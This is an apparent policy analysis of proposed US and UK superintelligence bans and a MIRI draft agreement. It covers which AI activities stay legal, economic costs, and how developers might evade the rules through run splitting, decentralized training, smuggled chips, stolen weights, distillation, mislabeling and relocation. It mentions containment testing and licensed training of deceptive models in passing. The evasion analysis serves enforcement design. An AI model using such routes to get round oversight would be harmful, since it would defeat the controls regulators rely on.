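Much defensive work doesn't require a superintelligence, though. Researchers can test containment methods on existing models, look for signs of hidden training runs and strengthen computer networks. A license could also let them train models to hack or deceive, below a fixed level of compute and at a monitored site. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly lets each country hold a total of up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for protective, medical and research purposes, and international inspectors visit the laboratories that make them.

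The law must also specify what the government can do with a superintelligence it seizes. ControlAI's draft sets no deadline for destroying forfeited weights that investigators need, so the government could keep a banned system for years as evidence. US law lets federal agencies hold chemical weapons only pending their destruction. An AI ban could let investigators keep the weights for a short period and require a judge to witness their destruction.

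## Working out what stays legal

Most people who build or use AI will never work with a superintelligence, but a ban could still affect them. The table shows how the US bill, the UK bill and the MIRI draft agreement would apply to eight common activities.

Each activity has two answers under the US bill, which contains a permanent ban and a temporary pause. The ban depends on what a system can do, so it could cover even a small model. The pause would stop work on any system trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, however harmless. An asterisk marks an answer that depends on regulations or agency rules that nobody has written yet.

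| Activity | US permanent ban | US pause | ControlAI's draft of the UK bill | MIRI draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a protein-structure model | Legal, unless it helps design weapons* | Legal below 10^25 FLOP | Legal, with precautions* | Legal if small; needs approval from 10^22 FLOP |
| Training a medical imaging model | Legal: it has none of the listed abilities | Legal, unless it adapts a model above the threshold | Legal, with light precautions* | Legal: far too small to need approval |
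| Training a chatbot with 10^24 FLOP | Probably legal, though it can deceive* | Legal: a tenth of the threshold | Legal, unless it materially improves a precursor skill* | Legal with approval, but at the upper limit |
| Selling a frontier model released before the ban | Disputed, because of its precursor abilities* | Legal, but the seller can't modify it | Legal, unless it is a superintelligence | Legal on monitored chips |
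| Fine-tuning a downloaded open-weight model | Legal, unless it adds a forbidden ability* | Illegal if the original took 10^25 FLOP or more | Legal, unless it aims at a precursor skill* | Legal for ordinary, small jobs |
| Using a coding agent in an AI laboratory | Disputed, because the bill targets AI that builds AI* | Legal with a released model, for work on smaller ones | Illegal if the agent chooses research methods without prior approval* | Legal, except for restricted research* |
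| Building a tool that finds software flaws | Unclear if it can also attack* | Legal below the threshold | Risky if it writes working attacks* | Legal within the compute limits |
| Safety and interpretability research | Legal, unless it creates a forbidden ability* | Legal if the weights don't change | Legal to study a model, risky to train dangerous behavior* | Legal, unless it materially advances AI* |

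The answers about the permanent ban assume that it covers systems with precursor characteristics. If those characteristics are only warning signs, as Stan reported, the ban would probably leave all eight activities legal.

### Scientific and medical models

Protein-structure models, of which Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 is the best known, predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. *Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction With AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports that AlphaFold 2 was trained on 128 processor cores for about 11 days. Even at full speed, those cores could have performed about 7.5 × 10^21 operations, which is below the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval. AlphaFold 2 also has none of the UK draft's precursor skills, since it only predicts shapes.

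Medical imaging models are usually much smaller. A typical network for reading chest X-rays performs about 6 billion operations to analyze an image, and about three times as many to train on one. Training it on 100,000 X-rays, 100 times each, takes about 2 × 10^17 operations, one fifty-thousandth of the MIRI draft's lower limit. The developer might still have some paperwork in Britain, because section 13 of ControlAI's draft applies to everyone who develops an AI system. But the burden must be proportionate to the risk, which is close to zero for an X-ray reader.

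The largest biological models are a harder case. The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, trained its Evo 2 model on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The model has 40 billion parameters, so its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the MIRI draft's upper limit. The institute would need an exception to train a successor that large.

The US pause wouldn't stop that successor, but the permanent ban might. In 2025 researchers used Evo models to design complete viral genomes, and 16 of the genomes produced working viruses, which infect only bacteria. A model that could design working viruses that infect humans might count as providing "uplift" in designing biological weapons, one of the precursor characteristics that Roll Call listed.

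Some medical products also depend on general models. Google built MedGemma, which can interpret medical images and text, on Gemma 3, a general model. The largest version of Gemma 3 took about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The MIRI draft would let hospitals keep using MedGemma, but Google couldn't train another general model with that much compute to improve it. Under the US pause, a company that had built a scan reader on a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP couldn't retrain the reader for a new scanner.

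### New chatbots and models already on sale

A chatbot trained with 10^24 FLOP would use slightly more compute than Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B, which took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. With 2026 methods, it would be much more capable. The US pause would allow the training run, while the MIRI draft would require approval and monitoring.

Under ControlAI's draft, what stays legal in Britain depends on how officials measure an improvement. A new model starts with random weights and no skills, so any competent chatbot gets better at hacking during training, even if it ends up far behind the models already on sale. The draft doesn't specify a starting point for the comparison. The home secretary could use the best model lawfully on sale, which would let small developers catch up but would also let more companies build models as dangerous as the leader's.

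The draft's manipulation skill could affect chatbots too. It includes persuading people into actions that cause serious psychological harm, such as "sustained social isolation". This could worry a company that trains a companion chatbot to keep lonely users talking. But the skill counts only if it isn't materially limited by the type of action, so a chatbot that could only persuade people to keep chatting would probably fall outside it. The draft also excludes opinions and conduct protected by Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, so persuading someone to vote a certain way should be excluded.

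Companies could probably keep selling the models they have already released. Tom's Guide notes that the US bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. The MIRI draft is meant to preserve access to current AI, and ControlAI's draft forbids deploying a model only if it is a superintelligence. A British minister could still suspend a model whose precursor skills had become dangerous. Companies couldn't be prosecuted for training they finished before the law took effect, because the US Constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights both forbid retroactive criminal laws.

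During the US pause, sellers of models above the threshold couldn't change them. A frozen model gradually becomes less useful because its training data doesn't cover new events, programming languages or methods of fraud. Its owner could partly make up for this by connecting it to a search engine or giving it new instructions, but better tools can also make a model more dangerous. Congress should therefore specify whether changing the software around a model counts as modifying it.

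Once the pause ended, any company selling advanced AI would need a charter, which the department could presumably refuse. A company might therefore have to withdraw a model it had sold throughout the pause, unless the department's rules protected models already in use.

### Downloaded models

An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download the weights. Meta announced in March 2025 that people had downloaded its Llama models more than a billion times. Many of these were repeat downloads, but no government could recall all the copies, so a ban can only restrict what people do with them.

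Under the US pause, the size of a model's original training run would determine whether someone could legally fine-tune it. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so anyone could still fine-tune it. The 405-billion-parameter version took almost four times the threshold, so a student who trained it on a few thousand cooking recipes would break the law. The student could instead use OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues. The department should publish a list of covered models so that users don't have to guess.

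The MIRI draft would hardly affect ordinary fine-tuning. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, or roughly three hours on one H100. The draft's limit for later training is more than 20,000 times higher.

In Britain, the purpose and effect of the fine-tuning would matter more than its size. Teaching a model to write recipes would be legal, but teaching it to break into networks would be a crime. Some hobbyists train models to stop refusing harmful requests, which falls between these two cases. This may add no new knowledge, but it makes the model more likely to use what it has. The UK draft doesn't make clear whether this counts as a material improvement in a precursor skill. The home secretary could settle the question in the regulations on precautions, at least as a matter of evidence.

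The two bills also differ on possession. Tom's Guide reported that the US ban would cover acquiring and distributing a superintelligence. The UK draft covers developing, deploying and operating one, so it might not apply to someone who stored the weights but never ran them. Parliament should add possession to the draft, with an exception for people who hand the weights over promptly.

### Coding agents and tools that find flaws

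A coding agent is a model that writes, runs and corrects programs with little help. Whether an AI laboratory in Britain could legally use one would depend on the task. The agent could repair the company's billing software, which isn't AI research, but it would come under the UK ban on automated research if it redesigned a training program without approval.

Ganglani worries that the US bill, in targeting self-improvement, would affect coding agents, such as one that writes and runs its own tests. Programmers use agents this way every day, rarely to improve an AI model. His concern is more realistic for the laboratories, where the program under test may be the agent's successor. Casar wants to halt AI that develops new AI "instead of humans", according to the Orlando Advocate. That wording would still allow an agent to help a human researcher, but the department would have to decide how much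 help to permit.

Tools that find flaws in software could be very useful to defenders. In August 2025, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency held the final of a competition for such tools. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task.

A system had to prove that a flaw existed by producing an input that triggered it, for example by crashing the program. Crashing a program is not the same as gaining access to a computer, so a developer could argue that such a tool lacks the hacking skill described in the UK draft. The argument fails if the tool also writes a working attack. Companies often hire security testers to write such attacks, because a working attack shows which flaws are urgent. But the company's permission doesn't help the developer, since the draft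 concerns what the system can do.

A developer who tried to keep a tool purely defensive could still face a charge of recklessness if the tool became materially better at hacking. A license for defensive tools, limited to approved customers, would protect developers better than leaving a jury to decide whether they were reckless.

The US sponsors would have the new department supervise the removal of a tool's ability to conduct "unauthorized cyberattacks". Defenders would lose little if the tool still worked as well for defense. Removing only the offensive ability might be difficult, because recognizing an attack takes much of the same knowledge as carrying one out.

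### Safety research

Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal calculations to explain its behavior. They normally don't change its weights, so the US pause would allow them to study even the largest public models. But they also train small helper models. For *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 helpers to identify patterns inside the Gemma 2 models. This took about 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 15 percent of the computation used to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The work would need approval under the MIRI draft if officials counted it as one training run, but most of the helpers would be far below the limit if counted separately.

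The MIRI draft's restrictions on research could also affect work on making models obedient. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions With Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used people's ratings to train versions of GPT-3 to follow instructions. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The researchers wanted models to follow users' intentions, but the training also made the models much more useful. If someone made a similar discovery under the draft agreement, officials could reasonably classify it as a material advance toward superintelligence.

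ControlAI's draft would give little protection to British researchers who train models to hack or deceive. It has no exemption for safety research, and it rules out the defense that intentional development was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". Researchers could still study dangerous behavior that a model already has.

### Whether specialized AI would be unaffected

Supporters of the bans claim specialized AI would continue. Casar said his bill wouldn't pause all AI, and he mentioned medical breakthroughs. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had signed a ControlAI campaign statement that praises "specialised AIs" for advancing science and medicine.

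For much specialized AI, the claim is right. Systems that read scans, predict protein shapes or forecast the weather have none of the precursor skills and usually need little compute. Even a self-driving car would probably fall outside the UK draft's rule on high-risk technology, which covers AI that can design, produce, modify or procure dangerous vehicles but doesn't mention driving them.

Under ControlAI's draft, developing a specialized system could be illegal if it specializes in a precursor skill. Section 7(2)(a) counts work designed to produce a material improvement in such a skill as facilitating superintelligence, and it does not exempt systems that can do only one thing. A bank could therefore face prosecution for training a better automated trader.

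Drug discovery is a more troubling example. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues described how they changed a program that normally avoids toxic molecules so that it looked for them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The program was not generally intelligent, and a ban on weapon design ought to cover what they did. But their company had built it to find medicines, and a drug company that improved a similar program could have trouble showing that it hadn't also improved the program's ability to find toxic molecules. Its best defense in Britain would be that people direct the search, so the program doesn't design weapons independently.

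The draft gives the home secretary a way to protect narrow tools. A skill counts as a precursor only if greater proficiency in it is "reasonably regarded as indicative of proximity" to superintelligence. A program that can only trade doesn't show such proximity by getting better at trading. The regulations could therefore count a skill only in systems that can apply it across many kinds of task. This would need care, because a program that can only hack might still be dangerous enough to restrict.

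#### When general and dangerous abilities improve together

Critics who accept exemptions for narrow tools could still argue that the range of legal AI would shrink, because general models tend to improve at everything together. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto compared models' scores on a range of standard tests. They found that a single underlying factor accounted for about 80 percent of the variation, so models that did well on one kind of test usually did well on the others.

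Dangerous skills can improve in the same way. In *LLM Agents Can Autonomously Exploit One-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested whether models could exploit 15 known software flaws. Given a description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 and GPT-3.5 exploited none. OpenAI sold both as general models. On this evidence, a company that only wanted to build a better assistant could produce a model that is much better at hacking, and under the UK draft the company might then have to defend itself against a charge of recklessness.

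Some people who want to stop superintelligence reply that companies don't have to build general models. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He would keep tools that lack at least one of these, and he thinks they could provide most of the benefits people want from AI. AlphaFold supports his argument, since it changed biology as a narrow system that predicts protein structures.

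Developers can also keep some dangerous knowledge out of a general model by filtering its training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. These models did much worse than unfiltered ones on tests of that subject, but just as well on unrelated tests. The gap remained even after the researchers trained the filtered models on 300 million tokens of the missing material. However, the models could still use dangerous information included in a prompt, so a model with a search engine might use what it finds. The UK draft would require filtering of this kind.

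Filtering probably works better for facts about germs than for hacking, which depends on the programming skill that customers are paying for. The sponsors can therefore promise to protect most specialized science and medicine, but they can't promise that general assistants will keep improving steadily. If they want the ban to last, they should admit that it would hold back some ordinary products.

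### What the lost work would be worth

Economists haven't estimated the cost of these bills. Existing estimates of AI's value can show roughly how much comes from AI that would stay legal and how much from AI that would be banned, because some estimates cover models people already have and others cover models nobody has built.

The benefits of existing models would mostly survive. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025) that American adults gained $97 billion from generative AI in 2024. They asked people how much they would have to be paid to give it up for a month, so the figure includes the value of free services that barely appear in GDP. The estimate depends on people's guesses about their own behavior, but even half that amount would be a large benefit to preserve.

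Businesses could also keep finding uses for the models they have. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise US GDP by only about 1 percent over ten years. He considered tasks that generative AI could already do or would soon be able to do, so much of that gain would still be possible under a ban. In 2023, Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent over ten years, but a larger share of that gain would probably depend on better models.

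These figures give a rough upper limit for the cost of a pause. The US economy produces about $30 trillion a year. If a 1 percent gain arrived evenly over ten years, delaying all of it by a year would cost about $30 billion in each of those years. Delaying a 7 percent gain would cost about $210 billion a year. The real loss should be smaller because the use of existing models would keep spreading during the pause. AI companies and their investors would bear much of the loss, since they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars partly in the hope of selling more advanced systems.

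A permanent ban might forgo much more. In *Explosive Growth From AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found it plausible that the economy would grow about ten times as fast as now if AI could do almost all human work, though they thought high confidence was unwarranted. Some systems that capable might not be superintelligent, so a ban might allow some of this growth. But the UK and MIRI drafts would stop much of the work leading to such systems.

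Such estimates are of little use unless they are weighed against the risk of disaster. Charles Jones weighed economic growth against that risk in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), using a model in which AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of causing human extinction. Under one common assumption about how much people value extra income, the model implies that society should keep using the AI until the total chance of extinction reaches about one in three. When he assumed that extra income matters less to people who are already rich, the acceptable chance fell to about 4 percent. Supporters and critics of a ban could therefore agree on its economic cost and still disagree about whether the ban is worthwhile.

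## Testing the ban against evasion

A ban is worth imposing only if developers can't easily get around it. How easily they can do this depends partly on who they are. A large company has money and chips, but many of its employees would know about an illegal project. A small group can keep a secret more easily but has little computing power. A foreign state can have money, chips and secrecy, and a domestic court can't punish it.

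The small group's main problem is time. If it ran 200 H100-equivalents at 40 percent of peak speed, it would perform about 8 × 10^16 operations a second and take about four years to reach the US bill's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The chips would cost about $6 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. If there were a 2 percent chance each month that an employee, supplier or landlord would report the project, officials would have about a 62 percent chance of hearing about it before the run ended.

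Better training methods would shorten the run. If they improved threefold a year, a group that waited a year before starting could reach the same ability with a run of about 16 months. It could save far more time by starting from someone else's model.

### Staying below the threshold

A company can train a model with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP without crossing the US threshold, and using 1 percent less compute makes no noticeable difference to the model's ability.

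In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of chips that combined high computing speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 that met the new limits because its connections were slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The Commerce Department took a year to extend the restrictions to such chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on a similar chip, the H800, using only about a third of the compute that the US bill would allow.

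A court shouldn't punish a company for staying within a published limit, but it is less clear how it should treat a company that divides one large project into several small ones. In *Branch-Train-Merge* (2022), Li, Gururangan and colleagues trained up to 64 specialist language models separately, then combined them. The combination predicted text as well as an ordinary model trained with 2.5 times as much compute. The specialists were tiny by 2026 standards, so this is weak evidence that someone could build a frontier model this way. But the law could easily close the loophole by adding up the compute for all the models a developer combines, and for successive runs on the same model.

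Adding up compute doesn't help officials catch a single, very efficient model that stays below the limit. They could catch it only by testing what it can do.

### Splitting work among providers

A 100-day run at the US threshold takes about 2,900 H100s. A customer could rent 290 from each of ten cloud providers, and no provider would see a suspiciously large job. The rent would still be about $14 million. The main disadvantage is that the machines would have to exchange data over the internet, which is much slower than the cables inside a data center.

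American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers make several smaller deposits to avoid the report. Congress made this a crime in 1986. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove that a gambler who split up his payments knew that doing so was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year. An AI law could likewise forbid dividing a training run to avoid a report, and it should specify what prosecutors must prove the defendant knew.

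Officials would still have to notice that the pieces belonged together. Under ControlAI's draft of the UK bill, large providers would send their returns to the same minister, but a return based on shares of capacity could omit a customer with 290 chips. If every provider reported customers with more than 100 chips, officials could add up the figures.

The customer could also rent through ten companies with different names. Since 2016, Britain has made most companies register the people who control them. The US Treasury dropped a similar requirement for American companies in March 2025, so Congress would have to restore it or make cloud providers collect the information.

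### Training over many scattered sites

In an ordinary training run, thousands of chips exchange updates after every step, which is too much data to send over the internet. Engineers can reduce this traffic by letting each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *DiLoCo* (2023). Eight groups of chips that communicated 500 times less than usual produced a model as good as one trained conventionally, though the models tested had no more than 400 million parameters.

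Others have since used related methods on much larger models. In November 2024, Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that it trained on a trillion tokens with machines on three continents. In March 2026, Covenant AI released Covenant-72B, which volunteers had trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It is one of the largest models anyone has publicly trained this way.

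| Model | Training compute | Share of the US threshold | Share of the MIRI draft's upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.6% | 6% |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 5% | 48% |

Compute grew eightfold in the 16 months between these two runs. At that rate, a public project would reach the US threshold in early 2028. Epoch AI estimated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that the largest such projects had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. At that faster rate, the date would be about spring 2027. Projects that start very small can grow quickly for a while, so the faster rate may not last.

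These projects show that the method works, but not that anyone could use it secretly, because they recruited participants in public and published their results. A secret project would probably have to own its sites or trust the people who ran them. To reach 10^25 FLOP in a year, it would need about 800 H100s, or 50 sites with 16 chips each. At about $500,000 a site, the chips would cost $25 million. To reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in the same time, it would need only five sites.

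The model's size is another obstacle, because each site normally has to hold a complete copy. Standard training methods use about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 16 H100s have room to train a model of about 80 billion parameters. The largest models have many times more parameters, though engineers can reduce the memory required.

If a register counted chips site by site and ignored sites with 16 or fewer, it would miss all 50 sites. The law should count all the chips that one owner controls or that work on the same job. The project would then be illegal, but still not easy to find. The MIRI draft would therefore also restrict research on training across scattered sites, although the published methods already work well enough to worry about.

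### Using smuggled or unregistered chips

The best evidence about hidden chips comes from American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because there are no published figures on successful smuggling. But even the lowest estimate is more than three times the number of H100s needed for a 100-day run at the US threshold.

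Prosecutors have broken up some large operations. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had shut down a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. A Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty. At about $31,000 per chip, that is roughly 5,000 chips, or 4 percent of the central estimate for 2024.

A larger case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, over an alleged scheme to divert servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth of them. Prosecutors alleged that the defendants had set up thousands of dummy servers to fool auditors who came to count the real ones. They didn't charge Supermicro itself.

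Inspectors could expose dummies like these by checking the secret key in every chip, at least where the real chips contain one.

A domestic ban has some advantages over export controls. American officials have little power inside China, but they can search a warehouse in Ohio. An evader at home also has to find electricity, cooling and technicians in the country where those officials are looking for the chips. However, an evader needs far fewer chips than China's AI industry does. Even a register that is excellent by normal standards could miss enough for an illegal run. If it covered 5 million chips and lost track of one in a thousand, the missing 5,000 H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP in 58 days.

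China's ban on bitcoin mining shows how hidden computing can survive a crackdown. Miners use specialized computers to earn new bitcoins. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, China's share of the world's bitcoin computing fell from 44 percent in May 2021 to zero in July, after the government ordered miners to stop. By September it was back to about 22 percent. The center relies on internet addresses, which miners can disguise, so part of the apparent recovery may be miners who had hidden their location in July. Either way, thousands of machines seem to have kept running despite China's strong police powers. Bitcoin miners can scatter their machines more easily than an AI developer can, because the machines don't need fast connections to each other.

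### Building on stolen or open weights

An evader who starts with a trained model can skip the large training run, the step officials are most likely to notice. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K2 in July 2025. Training it took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. A group with 200 H100s would need more than a year to repeat that training, but could download the weights in a day.

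The group could then improve the model with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 took at most about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which 200 H100s could perform in about 17 days. In practice it might take a few times longer, since chips work less efficiently in this kind of training. The group would also need skilled people and good training problems. But with this route, others would have weeks rather than years to discover the project.

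Governments cannot recall weights that people have already copied, but they can stop companies from publishing more capable ones. Under the US bill, the new department has to approve an advanced model before its developer deploys it. The department should treat publishing the weights as a separate decision from selling access, because a company can later cut off access but cannot take back weights that people have downloaded.

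Theft is the other way to get a trained model. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted them on a public forum. Insiders can also take secrets without being noticed. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, spent about a year copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers to his own account. Google found out months after he finished, and a jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026. An insider with access to a model's weights could copy them the same way.

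*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research institute RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribery to breaking into the building. Its recommendations include giving fewer people access to the weights and strengthening the software used for that access. It concludes that companies will have to invest much more before they can resist attacks by the most capable states.

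A limit on outgoing data would also help. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte. If the computer that holds them can send out only one megabit a second, a thief would need about three months to copy them over the network. Such a limit would suit a model still under test, but a service with millions of customers has to send out much more data.

Evaders can also copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. Anthropic competes with these companies, but its accusation suggests that customer checks should cover people who buy access to powerful models as well as those who rent chips.

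### Mislabeling a project

A company with its own data centers could register all its chips instead of hiding them, then lie about how it uses them. For example, it could describe a general model as a medical one or a training run as customer service.

Disguising a training run can be expensive. Rahman and Tajdari tested a disguise that mixed training with up to 20 times as much inference. At the highest ratio, a company would need about 61,000 H100s instead of 2,900 for a 100-day run at the US threshold. It could afford this only if most of the inference was real work for paying customers, so the disguise suits a large company much better than a small group.

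Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows that a large company can mislead inspectors for years. From 2009 it sold diesel cars with software that recognized an official emissions test and reduced pollution during the test. The company admitted installing it in about 11 million vehicles. American regulators began to suspect the fraud in 2014, after researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road.

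Inspectors should take their own readings at times an AI company can't predict, and rerun parts of its declared jobs. They should also talk to the engineers, though a law shouldn't rely on employees alone. A Volkswagen employee told California regulators about the company's emissions-cheating software in August 2015, against instructions, but by then Volkswagen had been selling the cars for about six years.

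Under ControlAI's draft, hiding or destroying required records carries at most two years in prison, while the main offense carries up to life. A developer who expects the records to prove the main offense therefore has an incentive to destroy them. Parliament could raise the maximum sentence for destroying evidence of a superintelligence project.

### Moving abroad

A developer may respond to a ban by leaving the country. China's bitcoin ban drove many miners abroad, and the US share of the world's bitcoin computing rose from about 17 percent in April 2021 to 35 percent in August. Some of that growth came from new American miners, but the speed of the change shows how easily an industry built on computers can move.

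An AI company can move its computing quickly by renting chips in another country. Its researchers are harder to move because they have homes and families. A law that covers researchers in the country who use foreign machines is therefore much harder to evade than one that covers only domestic data centers.

#### The reach of the UK bill

Section 38 of ControlAI's draft limits offenses to activities carried out in the United Kingdom, so work done wholly abroad is not an offense. Activities count as carried out in the country if a "substantial part" of the technical, computational, operational or organizational steps happens there.

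| Situation | Would it be an offense under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Engineers in London train a forbidden model on chips in Norway | Probably, because much of the technical work happens in Britain |
| A manager in California directs a forbidden project in London | Yes |
| A board in London funds a project whose staff and chips are all abroad | Unclear |
| British engineers move to Zurich and use chips outside Britain | No |

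The third case depends on whether the board's decisions are a substantial part of the organizational steps. The draft lists funding and approval decisions as evidence that someone controls a project, but only for projects carried out in the UK. Parliament should settle the question, because Google DeepMind could otherwise keep its headquarters in London while its teams abroad did the forbidden work.

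The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 applies to British citizens and companies anywhere in the world. Parliament could extend a ban on superintelligence development in the same way, but that would criminalise work that British engineers do legally in California. Britain also couldn't easily extradite them, because its treaty with the United States covers only conduct that is a crime in both countries.

The draft would require the home secretary's emergency plans to cover a superintelligence built abroad, and the annual international report to assess how people evade the law across borders. These duties would help the government notice a relocated project, but not stop it.

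#### The reach of the US bill

Tom's Guide describes the US ban as covering development in the United States. The sponsors' summaries don't mention work by Americans abroad. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court held that federal laws apply only within the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. So a court probably wouldn't apply the ban to an American company's laboratory in Singapore unless the text expressly covered it.

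Prosecutors would have two other arguments. The sponsors want to punish attempts to "circumvent" the ban, according to the release in the Orlando Advocate, and moving a project abroad might qualify if managers planned it at home. The ban would also cover acquiring and distributing a superintelligence, so the company couldn't bring the finished system back. Neither argument would stop the company from building it. Congress could fix this by copying the federal biological weapons law, which expressly covers crimes Americans commit abroad.

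The United States also has commercial power that Britain lacks. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange that left China in 2017 and claimed to have no headquarters, pleaded guilty in an American court in 2023 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. It had served American customers without following anti-money-laundering rules. An AI company that moved away but still wanted American customers would be vulnerable to similar prosecution. That threat would not deter a developer that only wanted to finish a superintelligence.

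Export controls could make relocation harder, because American companies design most AI chips. The sponsors list them among the tools for preventing superintelligence abroad. The government could refuse to license chip exports to any country that hosted a banned project. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited chip sales to most countries and controlled exports of the weights of the largest closed models. The Trump administration dropped it in May. That December, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

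Some members of Congress want stricter rules on AI exports. A bipartisan Senate bill introduced in April, whose full title refers to "covered high-risk actors", went to the Banking Committee (LegiScan, *AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026). A company escaping a ban would probably choose a friendly country rather than a high-risk one, so Congress would need export rules that applied to allies too.

### Which evaders a domestic ban could stop

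| Evader | Most promising routes | Main obstacles | Could a domestic ban stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded company | Mislabeling work or moving abroad | Inspectors, employees, loss of property and customers | Probably at home, but abroad only if the law follows it |
| Small group | Improving an open-weight model | Few chips and skilled people | Often, if it trains a large model from scratch; less often if it starts from an existing one |
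| Foreign state | Running its own program or stealing weights | Access to chips and expertise | No, though it could slow the program |

A company is the easiest of the three to stop, and in 2026 it is also the most likely to build a superintelligence. It has a known address, a large payroll and investors who don't want to lose their money. It could hide part of its work, but it would struggle to hide a project that required it to hire hundreds of people and buy tens of thousands of chips.

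A small group is less dangerous today because it can't match the leading companies' experiments. That could change if open models become good enough to do most of the research. Officials would then have to find a few hundred chips within weeks, which is harder than any of the searches described above.

A foreign state can ignore the ban on its own territory, but a domestic law can still stop it from renting American or British data centers through front companies, and can require developers to protect their weights against its spies. Scher and colleagues would also use export controls, sanctions and, if those failed, other means to disrupt a project. These are foreign policy decisions that a criminal court can't make.

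### Whether a ban hands the lead to others

The strongest practical objection to a national ban is that it would stop careful developers and leave reckless ones free. Scher and colleagues accept much of this objection. They estimate that an American pause might gain only about six months on China, and they think that even if China also stopped, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They also concede that a halt would give up America's technological lead.

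Leaders of AI companies make a similar point. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would pause too. In February, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he favored trying to slow down if other countries also did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites both statements in support of a pause, but a domestic law can't by itself ensure that other countries do the same.

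The disagreement over a US ban depends on how likely the ban is to make a rival stop too, and how much more dangerous the rival's superintelligence would be. Suppose a superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if American companies build it, and a 20 percent chance if a less careful rival does. A US ban then reduces the danger only if it has more than a 50 percent chance of leading the rival to stop. If both would be equally dangerous, any chance of stopping the rival is an improvement. The calculation leaves out the value of the extra time a pause would provide. It also leaves out the power that a controllable superintelligence would give its owner, which worries many opponents of a ban more than an accident does.

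Rep. Greg Casar replies that the bill combines a ban at home with a search for international agreements so that "no one, anywhere" builds an AI too powerful to control. Roll Call reported that the new department would have to work with the State Department on those agreements. Sen. Bernie Sanders has also urged Trump to negotiate limits with China's president, Xi Jinping. This answers the objection only if the talks succeed, and the bill's pause would start before anyone knew whether they had.

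Supporters have better reasons for acting first. The leading American companies are probably closest to building a superintelligence, so stopping them removes the most immediate danger. The six-month estimate is for how long a rival would take to reach the point where the Americans stopped. Going further could take longer, because the rival would no longer have newer American models to copy. Trump told the UN that the United States leads China "by a lot". If he is right, the United States could pause for longer before losing its lead.

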